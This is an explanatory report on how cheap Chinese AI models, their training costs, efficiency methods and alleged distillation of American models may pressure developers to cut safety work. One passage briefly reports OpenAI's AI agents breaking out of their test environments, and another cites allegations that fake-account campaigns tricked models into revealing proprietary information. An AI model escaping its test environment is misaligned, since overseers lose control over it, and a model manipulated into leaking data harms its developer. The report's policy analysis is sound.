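# Low-cost Chinese AI models and the pressure on AI safety investment

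## What is the worry about cheap Chinese AI models and safety?

The worry is that competition from Chinese AI models that are cheap, and that anyone can often download, will make the leading developers less careful. They may spend less on safety, test for less time, or release a model they would otherwise have held back. Since January 2025, Chinese companies have released models that come close to the best American ones in ability and sell for a fraction of the price. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have mostly come from the American companies OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Their best-known Chinese rivals are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen), and others include Z.ai, MiniMax, Tencent, Xiaomi and Baidu. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the weights,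 the numbers a model learned in training, and run or change the model on their own machines. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, makes the strongest form of the argument. It argues that if Chinese developers catch up with American ones, or come close, companies in both countries will probably feel more pressure to release models quickly and skip prudent safety measures. It adds that governments may become reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. This is a forecast, and the paper cites no case of an American company that cut a test short because of a Chinese rival. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the paper's recommendation of tighter limits on Chinese developers' access to American chips and models. *GT Economic Investigates*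 (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which is not impartial either, attributes American executives' later calls for a safety slowdown to a wish to keep their market dominance.

People without a product to sell have the same worry. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said in early 2025 that DeepSeek had "sped up the race, which isn't good for safety", according to The Standard's *International report warns against loss of control over AI*.

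### From cheap training to less safety work

The worry is that cheap training lets rivals catch up, which shrinks the leader's lead and lowers prices. With less time and thinner margins, the leader would then invest less in safety.

An AI model can be cheap to train or cheap to run. Training sets the model's weights, and the developer pays for it before selling anything. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and its cost grows with use. Companies usually charge for inference by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Cheaper training helps a newcomer build a good model, and cheaper inference helps it sell the model at a low price. *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, located DeepSeek's advance mainly in training, where its researchers got more work out of Nvidia's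 chips and so needed far less computing. Inference still took a great deal of computing, which CSIS expected to hold back Chinese companies that wanted to serve the whole world.

Efficiency may not be the only reason Chinese models are catching up. Anthropic also cites smuggled chips, American chips that Chinese companies use remotely in data centers abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Anthropic is right, Chinese models are cheap partly because American companies had already paid for some of the development.

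The capability gap is the number of months between a leading model and a rival's model of equal ability. If the leading company wants to stay in front, it has to fit any extra safety work into that gap. For example, a company with an eight-month lead can spend three months on additional tests and still release well before anyone else has an equal model. If its lead were only two months, a rival could have an equal model before those tests were finished.

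The size of the American lead depends on what one measures. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, says the gap narrowed dramatically in 2025, leaving the top American models narrowly ahead. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the Chinese lag at several months or more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivaled the best American ones on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* took this as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink, but the release is compatible with Amodei's estimate, since a model can match its rivals on standard tests and still trail them at hacking. The lead in dangerous capabilities is arguably the one that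 matters for the safety argument, and it is harder to observe.

Price competition is a separate source of the same pressure. Most corporate work does not need the smartest model, so customers can move routine jobs to a cheaper one. American companies have responded. *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was cutting the price of one model by 80 percent and that Anthropic had abandoned a planned increase. This pressure depends on price rather than on how close the race is, so a free model a year behind the frontier can take away paying customers without threatening anyone's lead. *The ‘death zone’* (The Next Web, 2026) identifies mid-market American developers as the companies hurt most by free models, because their models are too expensive to compete with the Chinese ones and not good enough to justify frontier prices.

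The worry is ultimately about safety investment, which has four parts: money and staff, a share of the developer's computing, time for testing, and willingness to delay or withhold a model. These parts can change independently. A company could hire more safety researchers and, in the same year, give its testers fewer days with each new model. A shrinking lead mainly affects testing time and willingness to delay, while thin margins mainly affect staff and computing, so a claim that safety investment rose or fell means little unless it specifies which part.

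Competition gives companies a reason to cut safety work. A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of the risks of general-purpose AI. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains how the cuts can spread. When one developer speeds up by spending less on safety, security and the study of its system's effects, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut as well. This is usually called a race to the bottom.

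Both works base their arguments on incentives. The behavioral evidence is thinner and only partly fits the claim. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took their opponent's earlier behavior into account and chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. American companies are ahead of Chinese ones, so if the result applies to real companies at all, Chinese developers would be more tempted to neglect safety, as would whichever American company trails the other American companies.

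At least one researcher on the Chinese side says he feels the race too. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his own specialist programming within six months to a year. He wrote that other companies would develop their models whatever he did, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He was writing about his career and didn't mention safety budgets, but the worry about them rests on the same reasoning, that restraint by one party changes nothing if the others carry on.

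### How the competition developed

The main events run from early 2025 to the autumn of 2026.

- On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers, and published its weights under a permissive license.
- On January 27, 2025, technology shares fell and Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value, the biggest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from a Stanford University institute.
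- Over the rest of 2025, Chinese open-weight models spread around the world, and Baidu, which had kept its models closed, began to publish the weights of some of its flagships.
- By July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of models.
- On July 17, 2026, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights) and which the company described, in Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026), as approaching the performance of Anthropic's frontier model Fable.
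- In October 2026, Moonshot followed it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company said rivals top American models on coding, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

Many observers compared R1 to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. CSIS thought the comparison premature because DeepSeek still relied on American-made hardware and because AI development is a continuing contest in which each side builds on the other's published work. The releases also did not close the gap in resources between the two countries. Brookings notes that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. American companies therefore face rivals that nearly match their abilities while spending far less, so the competition puts pressure on prices as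 well as schedules.

### Rival explanations

If safety investment at an American company fell after January 2025, cheap Chinese models would be only one possible cause. American companies may put more pressure on each other than Chinese companies put on them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of technology companies racing for market share and investors' cash, with Anthropic currently winning at OpenAI's expense. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, likewise attributes the race to the bottom to commercial incentives. The 2019 analysis of the race to the bottom predates the Chinese challenge and assumed only that several companies were working on similar systems.

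Timing is one way to distinguish pressure from Chinese models from pressure among American companies. If a company cuts safety work after a Chinese release, while losing customers to Chinese models, that would suggest Chinese competition is the cause. A cut that follows an American competitor's release, or that began before R1, would suggest another cause. In practice the two pressures are hard to separate. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that both companies are releasing cheaper models to keep customers who are switching to Chinese alternatives, and each such model also competes with the other American company's. The distinction still matters for policy, because export controls, the government limits on selling advanced chips to China, do nothing about a race between two American companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial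 Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, groups races between developers with races between states, but one participant saw very easy ways for industry to slow its own race and was less certain about the international one.

Competition may also have little effect on safety work. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* finds that the effect of safety work on the United States' position in the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". If that is right, a close rival gives a company little reason to cut safety work. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American lead in research at only a few months, but the advantage in computing at about nine to one. A leading American developer has perhaps 3.5 times the computing of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability,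 so it could move a good part of that computing to safety and security and still keep pace. However, a company does not have this advantage if its nearest competitor is another American company with a similar supply of chips.

Recent conduct gives this view some support. Parrack lists forced pauses and a canceled release at OpenAI in 2026, during a run of incidents in which the company's AI agents broke out of their test environments. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic postponed the training of its newest model by at least six weeks, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese technology report. It also adopted a trial rule that for 14 days after training a frontier-advancing model, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro had already been announced when Anthropic took these steps. So companies can still delay when they have a close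 rival, although nobody can say how much longer they would have waited without one.

Competition could instead raise safety spending. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems among the factors that can change the outcome of a race. There are hints of such a change in China. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro as fears of AI-powered cyberattacks grew. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) thinks it is becoming harder for the Chinese industry to treat safety as secondary.

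A near tie might even help governments agree. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that a truce makes more sense for both sides as a contest over powerful military technology gets closer. Anthropic's paper argues the opposite, that safety talks with China go best when the United States is well ahead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, makes the fullest case that competition can help safety. He calls the race to the bottom "very real" but describes a "Race to the Top" that works against it. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is one executive's recollection, and it concerns companies competing to hire the same people, not companies competing with a cheap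 model that anyone can download. Amodei adds that the effect is strongest when the company setting the example is in the lead. If so, a Chinese developer that caught up would weaken the race to the top as well as intensify the race to the bottom.

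## How much do Chinese frontier models cost to train?

The final training run of a leading Chinese model costs between a few million and a few tens of millions of dollars in computing, judging by the model sizes developers have published. Developing the model costs much more, and outside estimates of the total differ by a factor of about ten. Most of the argument about cheap Chinese AI goes back to the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3, which it released in December 2024 and then built R1 on. That figure is credible as the cost of a single run, and DeepSeek presented it only as that.

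### The V3 and R1 figures

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) measures training in GPU-hours, each equal to one chip running for one hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a variant of Nvidia's H100 chip for the Chinese market. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives about $5.6 million. This figure is an estimate that depends on the assumed rent, and at $4 per GPU-hour the same run would cost about $11 million.

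DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, mostly with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and learns from the attempts that score well. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek ran 512 H800s for about 198 hours to make R1-Zero, an experimental first version, and for about 80 more hours to make R1. Preparing example data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek put the cost at $294,000 in the supplementary material to the peer-reviewed version of the paper, which Nature published in September 2025. The three items add up to almost exactly that at $2 per GPU-hour.

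| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3 context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3 final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1-Zero | about 101,000 | $0.203 million |
| R1 | about 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| R1 example data | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| All stages | about 2,935,000 | about $5.87 million |

The $294,000 is the cost of turning V3, a finished model, into R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted that it comes on top of the roughly $6 million for V3, so quoting it as the cost of R1 understates even the computing cost about twentyfold.

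### What the figures leave out

DeepSeek disclosed the main omission in its V3 report, which states that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one component of a system to measure how much it contributed.) A developer has to run many such experiments, and abandon many of them, before it knows which final run is worth paying for. V3's own run went smoothly and never had to be restarted from an earlier saved state, so whatever DeepSeek spent on failures came before it and is missing from the total. The total also excludes salaries and the cost of collecting and cleaning data.

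During final tuning, DeepSeek taught V3 to reason by distillation from a model in the R1 series. The V3 cost table has no line for making that teacher model, and the 5,000 GPU-hours listed for final tuning could hardly have covered it, since R1-Zero alone later took about twenty times as many. The $294,000 figure for R1 also excludes DeepSeek's earlier trials of its method on a 30-billion-parameter model, which used older A100 chips.

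The rental price of chips already includes a share of the cost of buying them. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 H800s would cost about $61 million, before servers, networking and electricity. Training V3 occupied them for only 57 days. If the chips last four years, V3's share of the purchase is about $2.4 million, well within the $5.6 million rental estimate. The full price of the cluster therefore shouldn't be added to the cost of V3, but that doesn't mean a newcomer with $5.6 million could have done what DeepSeek did.

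The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reported that outside estimates for V3 run from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Part of that spread is probably because analysts count different things, since one may include a share of the company's research and another its entire stock of chips. The estimates support the claim that V3 cost much more than $5.6 million to develop, but they vary too widely to support much else.

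### Checking the reported run

A simple rule makes it possible to test whether DeepSeek's GPU-hours are believable:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

An operation here is one multiplication or addition. For each token, the model multiplies and adds once for every parameter in use, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust those parameters afterwards takes about four more. The rule counts only active parameters, the ones a model uses for a given token. V3 has 671 billion parameters in all but activates 37 billion at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

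6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The reported 2.788 million GPU-hours are about 10¹⁰ GPU-seconds. Dividing V3's roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations by that time gives about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip. Nvidia rates this kind of chip at a maximum of about 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers and twice that with the 8-bit numbers DeepSeek used for much of the work. V3's training ran at about a third of the 16-bit maximum, or a sixth of the 8-bit maximum, which is unremarkable. If DeepSeek had reported 500,000 GPU-hours, each chip would have had to sustain about 1,800 trillion operations per second, close to the 8-bit maximum, which would be good reason to disbelieve the report.

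Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model from July 2024, is a second test. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives its training time as 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on roughly 15 trillion tokens. The rule therefore gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is again about 330 trillion per second for each chip. DeepSeek's chips worked no faster than Meta's, and V3 took one-eleventh of the GPU time because it activates one-eleventh as many parameters per token.

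*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses more detailed formulas and reaches a similar result: a model of V3's design would take 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million GPU-hours to train. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computing than DeepSeek did.

Both checks rely on what DeepSeek disclosed. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but outsiders have to trust the company's figure for the number of training tokens. If the true number were twice as high, the final run would have cost about twice as much, and neither check would catch the error. Even then, the run would have cost only about $11 million, so the main uncertainty about V3's cost is how much DeepSeek spent before it.

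Other developers have disclosed final runs of similar size. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists several. OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, took 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours, fewer than V3. That would cost about $4.2 million at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. Apertus, a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, took about 6 million GPU-hours on newer chips. Neither was the strongest model of its day, but they suggest that a final run in the single-digit millions is fairly ordinary for a model with a moderate number of active parameters.

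### Estimates for 2026 models

Chinese models have grown since V3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the number of active parameters and training tokens for both versions of the model, which is enough to apply the rule. The dollar figures for V4 below are extrapolations that assume each operation cost the same as it did for V3, but DeepSeek may have used different chips or paid different prices.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Cost at V3's rate |
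| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $5.6 million |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | about $4 million |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | about $16 million |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | not disclosed | unknown | unknown |

The V4 estimates are probably too low. The V4 models were sometimes unstable during training, and DeepSeek at times had to restart from an earlier saved state, so it paid for some of the computing twice. The rule also covers only pre-training. For R1, the later reinforcement learning added about 5 percent to V3's GPU-hours, but V4's later training is more elaborate. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then combined them into one.

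Training after pre-training can matter a great deal. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes three successive Claude Sonnet models that were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. Reinforcement learning can produce gains like these, and a cost estimate based only on pre-training excludes what the developer spent on them.

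There is no reliable cost figure for Kimi K3. 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer on a Chinese financial news site, notes that Moonshot did not disclose the number or type of chips used for the main run, the number of training tokens, or the GPU-hours. It guesses that Moonshot's resources resemble DeepSeek's, with thousands of H100-generation chips. If Moonshot had trained K3 on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, the run would have taken about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and cost about $35 million at DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation. This indicates the likely scale, but the token count is assumed.

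Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters in total, but its training cost can't be estimated well from that figure without knowing what share of the parameters is active for each token and how many tokens the model was trained on. Readers need the same two numbers to judge any training cost quoted for a Qwen model or for Z.ai's GLM-5 series.

### How much of the saving is Chinese?

The most common mistake is to compare the cost of V3's final training run with an American company's total spending. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but that covers research and answering customers' requests as well as training.

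Final training runs are a small part of Anthropic's computing costs. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. At V3's cost per operation, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $170 million, less than 2 percent of Anthropic's computing bill for that quarter.

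The Chinese saving is much smaller when final training runs are compared with each other, and part of what remains comes from training later. Developers everywhere keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a company that follows the leader will need less computing to catch up even if its engineers are no better than average. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) links the results of different tests to put many models on a single scale of ability, and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer that matches an existing model needs about 64 percent of the original computing after three months, 41 percent after six months and 17 percent after a year.

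V3 and Llama 3.1 make a reasonable test case because V3 performed at least as well and came out five months later. Efficiency gains at the general rate would explain a factor of about 2.1 over those five months. The actual difference was a factor of 11, which leaves a factor of about five unexplained. Ho and colleagues' estimate of that rate is higher than earlier ones. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the trend would explain a factor of 1.6 and leave a factor of seven unexplained.

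The general trend therefore accounts for a minority of the saving in this case, and DeepSeek's engineers deserve credit for a real advance over Meta's. The rest of the saving is not necessarily a Chinese advantage, because Meta chose a design that uses every parameter for every token, which is expensive to train, while OpenAI's gpt-oss uses a sparse design like V3's. A comparison with a more economical American model would have left a smaller remainder, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish GPU-hours for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the closed models that V3 roughly equaled.

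For 2026, the disclosed numbers give only an upper limit on the part of the compute gap that ordinary progress doesn't explain. V4-Pro's pre-training took about a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations that Kaplan gives as the ceiling for most Claude models. DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the leading models by three to six months on reasoning tests. If the lag is six months, ordinary progress explains a factor of 2.4 and leaves a factor of at most four unexplained. If it is three months, ordinary progress explains a factor of 1.6 and leaves at most six or seven. The unexplained factor could be much smaller, because many Claude models used well under 10²⁶ operations. If a Claude model as capable as V4-Pro took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, a six-month lag would account for the entire difference.

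The two figures also aren't fully comparable. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, which the V4-Pro estimate leaves out. This makes DeepSeek look somewhat more economical than it was. Kaplan's statement also covers only most Claude models, and Vladimir Nesov, a forum member who replied to the post, thinks that Anthropic's Fable may well have used more than 10²⁶. He had guessed that the Opus 4 models took the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips, but halved that number after the disclosure. Estimates of how much Chinese developers save have often depended on such guesses about American developers, and guesses that were too high exaggerated the saving.

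Training costs have also fallen quickly within DeepSeek. V4-Flash took fewer operations to pre-train than V3, yet its base version beats that of V3.2, a later member of the V3 family, on most of the company's tests. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its next small model matches V4-Pro's base version while activating far fewer parameters. The newer model may not have been cheaper to train, since DeepSeek may have used more data, but the improvement fits the general trend.

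For the safety argument, this means a leader's head start would lose value even if Chinese engineers had no special methods. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, any company with a sixth of the leader's training computing can match today's best model in about a year. Getting there first is more expensive because the leader has to pay for the experiments that show what works. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though Anthropic's final training runs are modest in size. DeepSeek's chief executive has said much the same about his own company. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes him as saying "Money has never been the problem for us" and blaming the bans on shipping advanced chips.

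## How do Chinese developers stay close with fewer chips?

Chinese developers get more work out of each chip, learn from American models and published research, and use more American chips than China officially imports. Nobody has measured how much each of these practices narrows the gap with American models, which is why the American and Chinese governments can disagree completely about distillation. In early December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public American model on general tests. It was probably further behind in everyday work, and Chinese models are also further behind in hacking.

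### The size of the gap

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a public closed model matched or beat its score on a fixed index of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days because no stronger open-weight model had appeared. The gap grows by a day every day until the next such release, so a launch-day figure understates the typical lag.

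The research group Epoch AI instead averages the gap over time. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The two dates were four months apart on average, according to Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*. Epoch AI also estimates that since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and never by less than four.

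Government testers tend to find larger gaps. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing center, put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind, while DeepSeek estimated three to six. NDTV reported that Britain's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, and its questions can accidentally leak into training data. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers closed models more robust and useful than open models with similar scores, according to a summary by 4o4 AI. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, he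 estimates the gap at six to 18 months. But measures closer to real work don't always show a bigger gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

Hacking is the clearest case of a wider gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases that figure on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber skills. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found that Kimi K3 did significantly worse than the newest American models.

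All these measures leave out models that a company has finished but not released. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, gives an example. Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so the gap looked like two months. But Anthropic already had its stronger Mythos model internally in February, so the comment puts the true gap at about six months. For a company deciding how long to test a model, the relevant gap includes unreleased models, and outsiders can only guess at it.

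Estimates of one model's lag can therefore differ widely. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* put Kimi K3 a couple of weeks behind. Raschka's method gives 95 days. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months, partly because he expected the model to do better on benchmarks than in practice.

The gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed at times and widened at others. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, tracks it on Epoch's index of general ability. The American lead fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to 9 by November 2025. Kimi K3 later came within 5 points of Claude Fable 5.

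### Getting more from each chip

The best-documented efficiency methods are DeepSeek's, because the company described them in detail in its V3 report.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and in a conventional design every token uses every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model splits the largest part of a layer into many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Most layers of V3 have 256 experts, plus one that handles every token. A router scores the 256 for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. The layer adds up the experts' outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Because each token skips most of the experts, V3 uses only about 6 percent of its parameters for any one token, and Kimi K3 about 4 percent.

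The idle parameters still take up memory, so the method reduces computation but not memory use. It also wastes chips if the router keeps choosing the same experts, because the chips that hold them are overloaded while the rest wait. DeepSeek addressed this by slightly lowering the scores of busy experts and raising those of idle ones during training.

The second method reduces the memory needed for attention, the mechanism by which a model uses information from earlier tokens. To avoid repeating work, the model stores numbers for each token it has already processed. With standard attention, a model of V3's shape would store 32,768 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, or about 4 megabytes per token. DeepSeek trained V3 to compress each layer's numbers to 576, or about 70 kilobytes per token across all layers, and to work from the compressed version. For a text of 100,000 tokens, this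 reduces the memory needed from about 400 gigabytes, the capacity of five H800 chips, to about 7 gigabytes.

Few developers use standard attention at that scale, though. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reduces the same memory with a simpler method and needs about 516 kilobytes per token, about seven times as much as V3. The saving is greatest when a model serves customers or generates long attempts during reinforcement learning.

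Low-precision arithmetic uses fewer bits for each number. DeepSeek did most of V3's heavy multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16, which doubles the chip's maximum speed and halves the data it has to move. But 8 bits can represent only 256 values, so small numbers can round to zero and large ones can exceed the limit. DeepSeek therefore divided the numbers into small blocks and gave each block its own scale, so that one extreme value would not reduce the precision of all the others. It also added up the results at higher precision and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at 16 or 32 bits. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of a run at 16 bits.

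These methods explain how a company with few chips can build a good model, but they don't fully explain how it keeps up with a company that has many more, because the leader can read the same report. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. That ratio would be the same if Anthropic used all of DeepSeek's methods. An efficiency method helps a follower catch up only while the leader doesn't have it, and American companies publish too little about their closed models for outsiders to know how often that happens.

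### Published research and foreign chips

A company that copies a published method doesn't have to repeat the failed experiments behind it. Moonshot, for example, closely based the design of its 2025 model, Kimi K2, on DeepSeek's V3. China's AI industry is organized around open development, as USCC describes, so an advance at one company soon reaches the others.

Knowing that an approach works is sometimes enough to help a developer catch up. In September 2024 OpenAI showed with its o1 models that training a model to reason at length greatly improved its answers, but it did not publish the method. DeepSeek developed its own method and released R1 130 days after the first o1 model, by Raschka's count. It then published that method, which helped other developers, including American companies.

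Chinese developers also have more computing power than the number of chips in China suggests. They bought some American chips legally, such as the H800s that DeepSeek used for V3. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the think tank CNAS, lists smuggled chips and remote access to hardware in other countries as further sources. Remote access requires no imports, since the Chinese company rents a data center abroad and trains its models there over the internet. The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for the development of Kimi K3, according to Cornelißen's summary in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

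Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all the computing power it rents abroad, people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). An American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts such rentals. Z.ai is less exposed because it has partly switched on a data center that runs on Chinese chips, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

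### How distillation works

In distillation, one model (the student) trains on the answers of a stronger model (the teacher). The student has normally already learned a great deal about language and the world from its own pre-training. The teacher's answers give it worked examples of particular skills, such as fixing a program or proving a theorem.

Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs takes far less computing than having the student learn the same skill alone. In reinforcement learning, a model may have to attempt a hard problem hundreds of times before it succeeds, and every failure uses computing. The teacher's developer has already run those attempts, so the student can train on the successes.

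AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a very small early project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples, and used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. If each example had 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Alibaba's pre-training of the model on 18 trillion tokens took about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 300,000 times as many.

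When DeepSeek released R1, it tested the benefit of training a small model on a stronger model's output. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning and another only on examples written by R1. The first copy solved 47 percent of the problems in an American mathematics competition, and the second solved 73 percent. For a small model, then, training on R1's examples was both cheaper and more effective than reinforcement learning alone.

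An outsider who distills a closed model sees only the text it produces. OpenAI and Anthropic don't show users the full reasoning behind an answer, and a student model would learn the most from that reasoning.

### The accusations and the replies

Distillation is legal, and developers everywhere use it on their own models. The dispute is about companies that distill someone else's model against its terms of use, often through fake accounts.

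In February 2026 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web. In April the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged in a White House memorandum (NSTM-4) that "industrial-scale" campaigns, mainly from China, had used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and tricked models into revealing proprietary information, as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. Kratsios conceded that the copies do not match the full abilities of the originals, but objected that they sell for less and that their makers can strip out the safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

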